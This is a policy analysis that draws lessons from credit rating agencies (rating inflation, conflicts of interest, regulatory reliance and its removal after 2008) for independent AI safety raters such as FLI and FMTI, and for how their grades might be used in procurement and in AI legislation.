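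A slower reaction would give the company time, which AIG did not have, to fix the problem. But the damage might last longer. The price of a bond downgraded to junk can recover in months because other investors are free to buy it. A customer that has gone to the trouble of changing suppliers has little reason to change back when the grade improves.

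## How consequences change the raters

Rating agencies know that a downgrade can raise a company's interest payments or make investors sell its bonds. The company is usually also the agency's client, because it pays for its own rating. An agency may therefore hesitate to lower a rating that its analysts think is too high. The result is rating inflation, meaning ratings that are higher than the agency's own evidence supports.

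The best-known case involved packages of mortgages and other loans before the 2008 crisis. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) cites an International Monetary Fund figure that only 10% of the packages issued from 2005 to 2007 and rated AAA by S&P still had that rating in 2009. The housing crash would have lowered some honest ratings too, so a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang, also cited there, is better evidence of inflation. It found that the AAA portions of such packages were larger than an agency's own model allowed. The agencies blamed the complexity of these products, but researchers have since found signs of inflation in ordinary company loans.

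### Slower downgrades when they cost the client more

Many company loans have rating triggers that raise the interest rate when the borrower's rating falls. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, give the example of a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points over a benchmark rate if S&P rated it A+ or A, and 0.14 points at A-. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed what Disney paid, but one from A to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. An agency that cared only about credit risk would ignore this difference in cost.

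Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 loans of this kind to 510 companies. For each quarter, they worked out how much more interest the borrower would owe if its rating fell by one notch. They mainly compared each company with itself at other times and under other loans, because companies that accept such terms may differ from those that don't.

In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6% chance of a downgrade. When the downgrade would have cost one standard deviation more (about 0.12 percentage points of interest), that chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 25%. The downgrades that did happen came about 155 days later. The effect was stronger when the agency's rating alone determined the interest rate.

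It was also stronger for clients likely to be more profitable for the agency. These included companies that had borrowed heavily in the previous four years, although that result was no longer statistically significant when Herpfer and Maturana compared quarters within the same loan. They also included companies with speculative-grade ratings, which brought in 36% of Moody's revenue from rating corporate debt in 2020 but made up 19% of the ratings.

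Herpfer and Maturana tested several other explanations.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who expected good news accepted steeper penalties for a downgrade | Leave out the first two years of each loan, after which inside information is usually out of date | The effect stayed about the same |
| Companies with the most to lose hid bad news from the agencies | Look at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices collapsed in 2014–15, which everyone could see | Downgrades were concentrated among the companies that would lose least from them |
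| Companies borrowed less to avoid a costly downgrade | Compare how much new debt companies issued | No link to the cost of a downgrade |
| Agencies were protecting companies about to lose investment grade | Compare companies rated BBB- with the rest | The effect was no stronger at BBB- |
| Loans with steep penalties differ in some other way | Repeat the study on loans whose interest depends on accounting ratios | No effect |

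Manso's model suggests another explanation, that an agency might delay a downgrade because the downgrade itself would weaken the company. An upgrade wouldn't weaken the company, so Herpfer and Maturana checked whether agencies were also quicker to upgrade companies that would save money from it. They seemed to be, but the evidence was weak. The small size of the penalties is a better reason to doubt this explanation. The median downgrade would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year, and the average loan was $914 million, so few of these companies would have come much closer to default.

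Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, had already found favorable treatment earlier in the rating process. Moody's adjustments for off-balance-sheet debt, and for factors that are hard to quantify, were more favorable to companies whose loan interest depended on their rating. Kraft compared different companies, so some of the difference may reflect which companies choose such loans. The difference was smaller near the investment-grade line and when Fitch also rated the company. Kraft argues that a lenient rating would do more damage to the agency's reputation in those cases. Raters may therefore be more careful near a cut-off that many people watch.

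S&P in 2015 and Moody's in 2017 settled with the US government over their ratings before the crisis, and both renewed their commitments to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies were less reluctant to make costly downgrades afterwards. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more initial interest on loans that gave the agencies more reason to delay downgrading. Investors who later bought the loans knew less and got less compensation for this, so they probably bore most of the cost.

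### When the label is worth more than the information

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) shows how rules that favor high ratings can make honest research unprofitable, even if investors know exactly what the agency is doing.

In a simplified example, an agency can rate 100 bonds, of which 40 are safe, and it charges each company the full value of its bond's rating. If the agency spends $500 per bond to find out which are safe, investors trust its AAA ratings, and each AAA is worth $3,000 to the company that issued the bond. If it gives every bond an AAA, the ratings have no value as information. A new rule then lets investors hold less capital against AAA bonds, which adds the same amount to the value of every AAA, whether or not the agency did any research.

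| Value the rule adds to an AAA | Profit if the agency does research and rates 40 bonds AAA | Profit if it rates all 100 AAA without research |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $70,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| $2,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |

Once the rule adds more than about $1,170, the agency earns more by giving up research and selling only what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. In the full model, a smaller privilege can make ratings either more or less informative.

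Having someone else pay the agency may not solve this problem. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. These upgrades suit investors who want the extra return but would need more capital to hold a bond with a lower rating. One agency is limited evidence, but a safety rater that takes no money from AI companies may similarly want to please the people who use its grades.

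### Rating shopping and competition

A company can also get a rating that is too high without any agency favoring it. In rating shopping, a company approaches several agencies and uses only the best rating. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the best of their three ratings will be about 0.85 notches too high on average. Developers on Chatbot Arena could gain from luck in the same way.

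Ratings shopping works only if the company can keep the other ratings from being published. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States, even when the company refuses to pay. Shopping is easier with packages of mortgages, because an agency cannot rate one if the issuer withholds the data.

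Becker and Milbourn studied whether the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch, made S&P's and Moody's ratings worse. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

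Accounting figures predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so default doesn't seem to have been harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency keeps its standards up partly to protect future profits, so it has less reason to do so when competition reduces those profits.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disagree. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence from other kinds of ratings is mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurers improved after S&P began competing with the established agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch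 gained market share, but lower after DBRS did.

In Manso's model, competition can cause too many downgrades, because his agencies care only about accuracy and a borrower's interest rate may depend on its lowest rating. His argument for charging the rated company a small fee also depends on the agency valuing its reputation much more than the fee. Herpfer and Maturana's results for profitable clients suggest that this is often not true in practice.

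The need to protect a reputation for accuracy constrains AI raters even less. Becker and Milbourn note that competition seems to improve the work of stock analysts, whose short-term predictions investors can soon check. Nobody can check an AI company's safety grade that way.

### Who funds the AI raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no money from large technology companies, developers of artificial general intelligence or governments, according to its *Finances* page. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, much of it from an endowment. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who donated in 2021 and has no role in its decisions. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin has said that his gift does not mean he agrees with FLI's current political position on AI. Elon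 Musk paid for FLI's first research grants, but FLI has still given his company xAI an F.

FLI has a closer tie to Anthropic, the company with its highest grade. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors and a past donor, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. FLI says he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The grades come from outside reviewers, and SaferAI also ranks Anthropic first, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. But FLI's staff choose the indicators and prepare the evidence.

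FLI's political goals probably affect the grades more than its donors do. It campaigns for stricter AI laws, and one of its indicators is how a company engages with such laws. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by FLI that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Lobbying against safety laws may well make AI more dangerous, so FLI has a reason to count it, but a company can lose credit for disagreeing with FLI about policy.

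The other raters have different ties to the industry. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, which gives it a stake in how that framework scores. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2025 FMTI, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that the scores were already final, that Klyman then left the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. This addresses the period after Klyman took the job, but the hope of a job could influence a rater earlier.

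Artificial Analysis launched its safety index alongside a list of AI risks it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Its other partners include AI21 and NAVER, which develop models, and CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, which sell security products. The index initially covers the harms that these partners identified as most concerning and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where Artificial Analysis considers the right answer a matter of judgment. Partners can therefore influence what the index measures without changing any model's score.

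Some of the evidence behind the grades also comes from people with ties to the companies. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and other ties to the outside organisations that test their models. OpenAI named only three testers with no financial ties: the British and American government institutes and the nonprofit METR. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, but that the payment does not depend on their conclusions.

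OpenAI's testers also included FAR.AI, which publishes the security leaderboard on which OpenAI's safeguards held. OpenAI did not say whether it has any financial tie to FAR.AI. FAR.AI's automated attacks leave less room for favoritism than a panel's judgment would.

### Dependence on access

A rater that takes no money from companies may still need their cooperation. FLI's survey is voluntary, and companies can skip any question. Credit rating agencies face a similar problem, because they see a company's private information only if the company pays them.

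A fee gives a rater a reason to raise a grade, while a rater that depends on companies for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them and to ask questions they are willing to answer. FLI says it designed its indicators around what companies disclose. Public reports of outside tests have similar limits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told FLI that they have the final say over what is included about those tests in the documents they publish with a model.

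So far, neither FLI nor the FMTI team seems to have softened its grades to keep companies cooperating. xAI stopped answering FLI's survey and then fell from a D to an F. The FMTI team made its index harder in 2025 and scored companies that refused to submit a report. Both raters grade companies that don't cooperate, as Moody's does with companies that refuse to pay, so a company gains little by staying silent. But if most companies stopped cooperating, the raters would have to choose between grading on little evidence and asking companies for less.

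### If a grade decided contracts

Nobody has yet observed how AI raters behave when a large contract depends on a grade. But experience in finance and AI companies' responses to proposed laws suggest that several problems could arise.

A company that narrowly missed a contract would probably challenge its grade in court. FLI's grades would be hard to defend because its reviews are confidential and it has no fixed weights. FLI spent $5 million on staff in 2025, so a long lawsuit against a large technology company could be a serious burden. To protect itself, FLI might rely more on items that anyone can count, such as published policies, which are the easiest for companies to satisfy without changing what they do.

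If a grade had legal force, companies would also lobby over its indicators, much as some have contested AI laws. According to FLI's evidence sheets, Google DeepMind opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, and Meta lobbied European officials to exempt open-source models from parts of the AI Act.

Consultants would probably offer to prepare companies for a rating, and raters might want to sell such advice themselves. A rater that did so would be paid by some of the companies it grades, even if the rating itself was free. If a buyer accepted any recognised rating, companies could choose the most lenient rater, and new raters could compete by grading generously.

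A fixed pass mark would make small favors valuable. OpenAI's latest FLI score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. Suppose a contract required a C+ and four reviewers graded each domain. One reviewer who raised OpenAI's grade by a third of a letter in two domains would lift its score to about 2.305, enough to qualify. The reviewer might do this because they didn't want a company to lose a contract over such a small difference. Another might mark the company down to strengthen the case for regulation. A buyer could reduce both temptations by not telling reviewers its pass mark, though the mark would be hard to keep secret once companies started to lose contracts.

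## Taking credit ratings out of the rules

After the 2008 crisis, governments tried to take credit ratings out of rules they had been writing since the 1930s. By 1997, more than 1,000 American securities regulations referred to officially recognised rating agencies, and rules on banking, real estate and pensions contained another 1,200 references. *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, a 2018 law review article by Mollengarden, describes an earlier attempt in 2003, when the SEC asked the industry whether it should remove the references from its own rules. Moody's said rating agencies could manage without them, but most respondents wanted the SEC to find a replacement first. The SEC saw no replacement and made no changes.

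### The American order to remove every reference

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations. Each agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute a standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. Mollengarden compared one rule from each of five agencies before and after.

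| Agency | What the rule covers | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Foreign banks that hold customers' money | Over $1 billion of capital, or a rating in the top two categories | Over $1 billion of capital |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Certificates of deposit that foreign banks keep as a reserve | An investment-grade rating | "Adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" |
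| National Credit Union Administration | How credit unions check brokers | Consider rating agencies' reports, among other sources | Consider "external assessments of creditworthiness", among other sources |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Debt that Federal Home Loan Banks may buy | An investment-grade rating | "Investment quality" |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Short-term debt that foreign banks may pledge | One of the two top ratings | No change by 2017 |

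Under the Comptroller's rule, a borrower has adequate capacity if default is unlikely and full, timely repayment is expected, a definition Mollengarden finds close to circular. The phrase "adequate capacity" also resembles S&P's description of a BBB borrower. But the bank now has to judge the borrower's capacity itself, and a downgrade to BB+ no longer determines whether the borrower meets the standard.

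The SEC took five years to change its main rule for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and try to keep each share worth exactly $1. The old rule limited them to debt in the two highest short-term rating categories, or unrated debt of similar quality, with at most 3% of a fund's assets in the lower category. In 2011 the SEC proposed that each fund's board sort its investments into these two tiers without ratings. Funds replied that nobody would be able to tell the tiers apart.

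In 2014 the SEC proposed a single test instead, that the borrower have an "exceptionally strong capacity" to pay its short-term debts. To explain this, it cited the rating definitions of Fitch, Moody's and S&P. Funds objected that the test was still too vague. The final rule of 2015 requires only that an investment pose "minimal credit risks", which it does not define. It lists factors for the board to consider, such as the borrower's finances and its position in its industry. The rule still mentions a downgrade as one example of an event that funds might use in a stress test. The SEC said that in practice fund managers would still have to watch for downgrades.

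Mollengarden concludes that federal agencies complied with the wording of section 939A but changed little. Bradshaw (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, also found that substantial regulatory reliance persisted. Investors do still seem to read ratings, but they can do so without relying on them mechanically. If a fund's managers can decide to keep a bond after a downgrade, the rule no longer has the effect that worried its critics. Nobody has shown how often funds do this.

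The work was slow, and the SEC did not take ratings out of Regulation M, which restricts trading around new share and bond sales, until 2023. More work by federal agencies would not end all reliance on ratings, because Section 939A does not cover private contracts, such as the ones that brought down AIG, or the state officials who regulate American insurers.

### What American banks use instead

Banking regulators had a harder task than the SEC, because a capital rule needs a number. For lending to foreign governments, they chose the country risk classes of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. The calculation has three steps:

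1. The bank looks up the country's class, which runs from 0 for the lowest risk to 7 for the highest.
2. It converts the class into a risk weight: 0% for classes 0 and 1, 20% for class 2, 50% for class 3, 100% for classes 4 to 6 and 150% for class 7.
3. It multiplies the loan by the weight and then by 8%, the basic capital requirement.

A bank therefore needs $1.6 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a government in class 2. If the OECD moves the country to class 3, the bank needs $4 million, and in class 4 it needs $8 million. The rule no longer refers to rating agencies, but it still has cut-offs, and an outside body still decides which side of them a country falls on.

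The OECD publishes the classes to set minimum premiums for export credits. Mollengarden notes the OECD's warning that they "are not sovereign risk classifications" and should not be compared with agencies' ratings of governments. The OECD does not classify its high-income members, and the American rule gives those countries a weight of zero unless they have recently defaulted. Germany and Italy therefore both get a weight of zero, though the agencies rate them many notches apart.

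For securitisations, regulators replaced ratings with a formula. A securitisation pools many loans and sells the pool in slices, with losses hitting the lowest slice first. The bank starts with K, the capital it would need against the loans themselves, which is 0.08 per dollar for ordinary company loans. It then adjusts K for W, the share of the loans that are seriously overdue or in default:

Kₐ = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

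Suppose a slice starts to take losses when the pool has lost a share A and is wiped out at D. Any part of the slice below Kₐ needs a dollar of capital per dollar invested. If the whole slice lies above Kₐ, the capital per dollar is

[e^(−(A − Kₐ)/(0.5Kₐ)) − e^(−(D − Kₐ)/(0.5Kₐ))] × 0.5Kₐ/(D − A)

with a minimum of 1.6 cents. The table applies this to two slices of a pool of company loans.

| Share of loans seriously overdue | Capital per $100 of a slice that absorbs losses from 10% to 20% | Capital per $100 of the slice that absorbs losses above 20% |
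|---|---|---|
| 0% | $22 | $1.60 |
| 1% | $26 | $1.60 |
| 5% | $44 | $1.60 |
| 10% | $66 | $2.12 |

Required capital rises steadily as borrowers fall behind, without the sudden jumps that downgrades used to cause. That is an improvement on the country classes. But the formula treats all ordinary company loans alike until a borrower stops paying. At first, a bank needs no more capital for a pool of weak borrowers than for a pool of strong ones, though a competent rating agency would notice the difference.

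### International principles and the European rules

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from large economies. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) asked national authorities to remove or replace references to ratings "wherever possible", but only once they had a safe alternative. Banks and investors could still use ratings as one input to their own judgment, though the FSB expected more of large banks than of small ones. It also said that firms should not let rating changes automatically trigger large collateral calls, as had happened to AIG. Central banks, it said, should judge for themselves which assets to accept.

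The G20 governments endorsed the principles that November. Mario Draghi, then chair of the FSB, warned that investors had relied on ratings for so long that they had lost the ability to assess borrowers and would have to rebuild it. He said it would be "a long journey", ForexLive reported.

In 2013 the FSB found that the United States had gone furthest in removing ratings from its rules and that the EU had made significant progress, while most other countries were slower. A year later, the FSB (2014) called national action plans a significant step but said that countries had more to do. According to Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on 'uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance*, it also warned that countries might replace mechanical reliance on rating agencies with mechanical reliance on a few other measures. The American use of OECD classes fits that description fairly well.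 The 2014 review is still the most recent key document on the FSB's web page *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings*.

The EU took a gentler approach in 2013, when it amended its regulation on rating agencies for the second time. The amendments required financial firms to make their own credit assessments and not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. They also required the EU's supervisory bodies to remove, where appropriate, any references to ratings in their guidelines that could lead to such reliance. In 2014 the supervisors defined this reliance as acting on a rule based on ratings that leaves no discretion. Under a 2017 regulation, the manager of a European money market fund may consider a rating as long as it is not the only basis for the decision.

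The 2013 amendments also set a goal of deleting all regulatory references to ratings from EU law by 2020, provided that suitable alternatives existed. The EU missed that goal. Its revised bank capital rules, which took effect in January 2025, still let banks use ratings to set risk weights under the standard method, though banks must also do their own checks. Much of this follows the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital. In 2013, the FSB identified that framework as the one that relied on ratings more than any other international standard.

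### Mortgage securities held by American insurers

Economists have most closely studied a replacement for credit ratings that state insurance regulators adopted before Dodd-Frank. By 2009, agencies had downgraded many of the mortgage securities that insurers owned, and the insurers faced much higher capital requirements. The regulators' national association, the NAIC, hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on each security backed by home loans. A year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgages. The regulators paid for these estimates, so the modellers had no need to please the issuers.

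The new capital requirement depends on how a security's expected loss compares with its value in the insurer's accounts. Suppose a mortgage security has a face value of $100 and the model's expected loss is $30. An insurer that carries the security at $100 has yet to account for any of that loss, so it needs a lot of capital. An insurer that has already written it down to $70 has no further expected loss, so it gets the lowest capital requirement, which was then 0.4% for a life insurer, or 28 cents. Under the old rules, a CCC rating would have required 23%, or about $16.

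The write-down recognises the $30 loss, so the lower charge makes some sense. But $30 is only an average. If house prices fall further and the security loses $50, the insurer has almost no capital set aside for the other $20.

*Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) compared downgraded mortgage securities with other downgraded assets. After the change, insurers were much more likely to keep the downgraded mortgage securities, and the difference was larger among insurers short of capital. We would expect this if the old rule had been forcing sales. But insurers also bought more of the riskier new mortgage securities, crowding out other investors. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) also found that the new measure lowered capital requirements.

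The reform therefore removed both a cliff effect and a safety buffer. The regulators could have kept the buffer by using the same loss estimates but requiring capital against worse-than-average outcomes. Many insurers were in trouble when the regulators made the change, which probably made a lenient version attractive.

The capital that American insurers must hold against most other bonds still depends on agencies' ratings, and the current dispute is about private ratings. A private rating goes only to the borrower and its investors, so outsiders cannot compare it with the borrower's later record. Insurers have bought many more privately rated loans in recent years, often with ratings from small agencies. When the NAIC's analysts assessed 109 of these investments themselves, the agencies' ratings were on average almost three notches higher than the analysts' own. Defenders of the agencies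 can reply that the analysts may have been too strict, and it would take many years of default records to show whose ratings were more accurate.

Since January 2026, the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own view by at least three notches. This makes reliance on ratings less mechanical, but the regulator must employ people who can assess complicated loans. It also creates a new cut-off, because analysts can't challenge a rating they consider two notches too high.

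### Why the reforms stopped short

Mollengarden blames the design of section 939A. Congress thought that investors relied on ratings too much, which implies that some reliance is fine, but it ordered agencies to remove every reference to ratings. The agencies mostly liked their old standards and rewrote them in vaguer words. He suspects this could even increase reliance, since a fund manager who has to justify an investment to an inspector under a vague rule can point to a good rating.

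He also sees a contradiction in the act. Other sections are based on the assumption that investors like inflated ratings, because high ratings let them buy what they want, yet section 939A relies on the same investors to judge risk for themselves. The insurers' experience with private ratings suggests that his worry is justified.

He prefers the EU's approach, because words such as "where appropriate" let regulators openly keep a useful reference to ratings and revise the rules as they learn. But that flexibility also let the EU leave ratings in its bank rules. In 2009 the SEC considered removing ratings from its money market rule but kept nearly all of them. It would probably not have reversed that decision within a few years without an order from Congress.

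Mollengarden also questions whether over-reliance is the real problem. He argues that even if every investor relied only on ratings, this would be harmless as long as the ratings were accurate. Manso's model suggests that accurate ratings can still do harm, because a low rating can bankrupt a company and so prove accurate.

Many scholars explain the weak reforms more simply, saying that the industry did not want strong ones and regulators gave way. Some evidence supports this. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to create a system for assigning rating agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own, unless the SEC found a better option. SEC staff recommended a roundtable, and the SEC never created the system. In Europe, a company hiring two or more agencies only has to "consider" appointing a small one. Mollengarden sees signs of lobbying in that wording.

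The political scientist Bart Stellinga disagrees. *Why performativity limits credit rating reform* argues that European policymakers were unable to fix the problem, rather than unwilling. Any measure of risk that many investors follow will change the risk, so regulators cannot avoid this effect by choosing a different measure, and some of the alternatives could be worse.

Market prices are the most obvious alternative, and Partnoy had recommended them, but they move faster than ratings. Suppose a rule makes banks hold more capital against a bond when its credit spread widens, and some banks sell the bond instead. If bad news widens the spread by 1 percentage point, and each widening causes sales that widen it again by half as much, the spread ends up 2 points wider. Partnoy faulted the agencies for hardly changing their ratings in October 1998, but a rule tied to those ratings would not have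 forced anyone to sell that month.

A single public rating agency would not charge issuers, but everyone might follow it, so its mistakes would spread further than those of three competing firms. Standardising the agencies' methods has the same drawback. "If the government is wrong, everybody is wrong", a European banking regulator told Stellinga and Mügge for *The regulator's conundrum* (2017).

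Stellinga and Mügge interviewed 15 people, including senior regulators and staff of rating agencies and banks, to learn why the EU had not taken control of rating methods. Agencies try to rate borrowers without regard to the ups and downs of the economy, so they react slowly, which can lead to large downgrades in the middle of a crisis. Ratings that tracked current conditions would change more often, which could also be destabilising. Regulators did not know which approach was better, and they doubted that they could judge a method more accurately than the agencies could.

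In 2011 the European Commission proposed that credit rating agencies get approval from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, before changing their rating methods. ESMA led the opposition because it feared investors would treat an AAA rating as officially approved. The EU settled for requiring agencies to tell ESMA about important changes. It also requires them to test their methods against past results and review any that perform unexpectedly badly. The agencies had opposed much of this scrutiny, which suggests they didn't simply get their way.

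This is good evidence that regulators had honest doubts. But regulators who had given in to lobbying would also have had reason to call their decision cautious, and ESMA would have been blamed for any method it approved. The argument explains why nobody wanted to certify rating methods, but not why the EU kept ratings in rules where American regulators managed to replace them.

Mennillo and Sinclair doubt that changing the rules can do much to reduce the agencies' influence. They discuss a reversed version of Partnoy's licence theory, in which closer supervision makes ratings look more trustworthy and so increases reliance on them. Efforts to promote competition have not reduced the big agencies' dominance either. Of the more than 80 agencies worldwide, three still have over 90% of the market.

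### The Federal Reserve's bond purchases in 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic hit in March 2020, companies struggled to borrow, and the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time in its modern history. It had to decide within days which of many hundreds of companies qualified, and it chose those with investment-grade ratings. Section 939A did not prevent this, because it covers regulations and the Fed set the condition in the terms of an emergency program.

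A simple cut-off would have excluded companies just as the pandemic pushed their ratings down to junk, so on 9 April the Fed tied eligibility to ratings on an earlier date. A company qualified if it had been rated at least BBB- on 22 March, the day before the Fed announced the program, and was still rated at least BB- when the Fed bought its bonds. Companies with several ratings needed two that met the standard. S&P downgraded Ford to junk on 25 March, but Ford remained eligible.

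The fixed date meant that a company could fall three notches, from BBB- to BB-, without losing access. It also took some pressure off the agencies, since a downgrade to BB+ in April no longer determined whether the Fed would help. But a company that had lost its investment-grade rating a week before that date was not protected, and the BB- minimum was itself a cut-off. A fixed date also suits a program that lasts months better than a permanent rule, because ratings become less informative as they age. The European Central Bank similarly agreed that April to keep accepting as collateral many bonds that had been eligible on 7 April, even if they were later downgraded to junk.

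Both central banks belonged to the FSB, which had told them ten years earlier to make their own credit judgments. They went back to ratings because ratings already covered most large companies and were widely understood. American bank regulators had managed without ratings because they could use counts of overdue loans and OECD classes instead. A government that lost confidence in an AI safety grade would have no such figures to use, and its staff, like the investors Draghi described, might never have learned to judge the companies on their own.

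## AI ratings in procurement and law: what exists and how a cut-off would work

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union don't appear to attach consequences to published AI safety ratings, and neither do the leading bills in Congress. Governments don't seem to use the ratings in their purchasing rules either, although FAR.AI has proposed that they do. Insurers and large companies rarely publish their contracts, so some may already require a minimum grade without the rater knowing.

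For now, ratings seem to be one source of advice among others. eWeek suggests using FLI's index to compare how suppliers are governed, and recommends that buyers also ask for recent test results, incident response plans, and an explanation of any important change to a company's safety commitments. A buyer who did all this would be using its own judgment, and a small change in a grade would rarely determine which supplier it chose.

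The US government restricts which AI it buys, but not based on companies' safety grades. According to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, an earlier presidential order set a condition on models' answers, limiting purchases of "woke" systems that "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI".

### What the laws and bills rely on

Lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure so far. The newest American bills would add outside checks, by private organisations or by the government.

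| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Companies' own assessments, which they report to a regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Disclosure |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Private judgment, by an auditor that each company hires |
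| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Private judgment by verification organisations, before the government approves a release |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Private judgment by verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government tests |

The California and New York laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Neither state grades the frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will also matter for AI policy elsewhere. Officials could use ratings informally while implementing these laws. SaferAI already scores the frameworks, and an official without time to read them all might start with those it scored lowest, though no law requires this.

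In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

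A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the accord doesn't say when the auditor must finish. Still, an auditor with access to a company's records could check claims that FLI has to take on trust. The audits' value will depend on that access, whether the companies publish the results, and how independent the auditors are of the companies paying them.

The three bills in Congress go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

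Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations.

These organisations would have far more power over companies than today's raters do. Under MONITOR, a favourable report could help determine whether a company may sell its product, which is close to what Partnoy meant by a regulatory licence. This could recreate the problems of the credit rating agencies, especially if companies could choose and pay their own verifiers. An approval is also a cut-off, since a model either gets one or doesn't.

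The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. The bill's sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Government testing avoids relying on a verifier that wants to keep its clients, but the government would have to hire people who can do the work.

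The US government already does some testing of AI models. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June a presidential order asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

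The government has also blocked a model without using any rating. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to a model from OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have the institute's two highest scores. A company can have better safety practices than its competitors and still build a more dangerous model, because the most capable models can do the most damage. A purchasing rule based only on company grades would not account for the danger of a particular model.

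### How ratings have influenced lawmakers

The clearest link between a rating and a law is still the FMTI's reported influence on the EU AI Act and on a bill in Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. The claim comes from the raters themselves, Wan and colleagues, and lawmakers could have found similar ideas elsewhere. But the influence is plausible, because the index already listed 100 things a company could disclose.

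Writing a rater's list of indicators into law is much safer than writing in its scores. A legislature can debate each indicator, drop the ones it dislikes and keep the rest unchanged when the rater revises its method. If a law refers to the score, the rater can change companies' legal duties just by changing an indicator.

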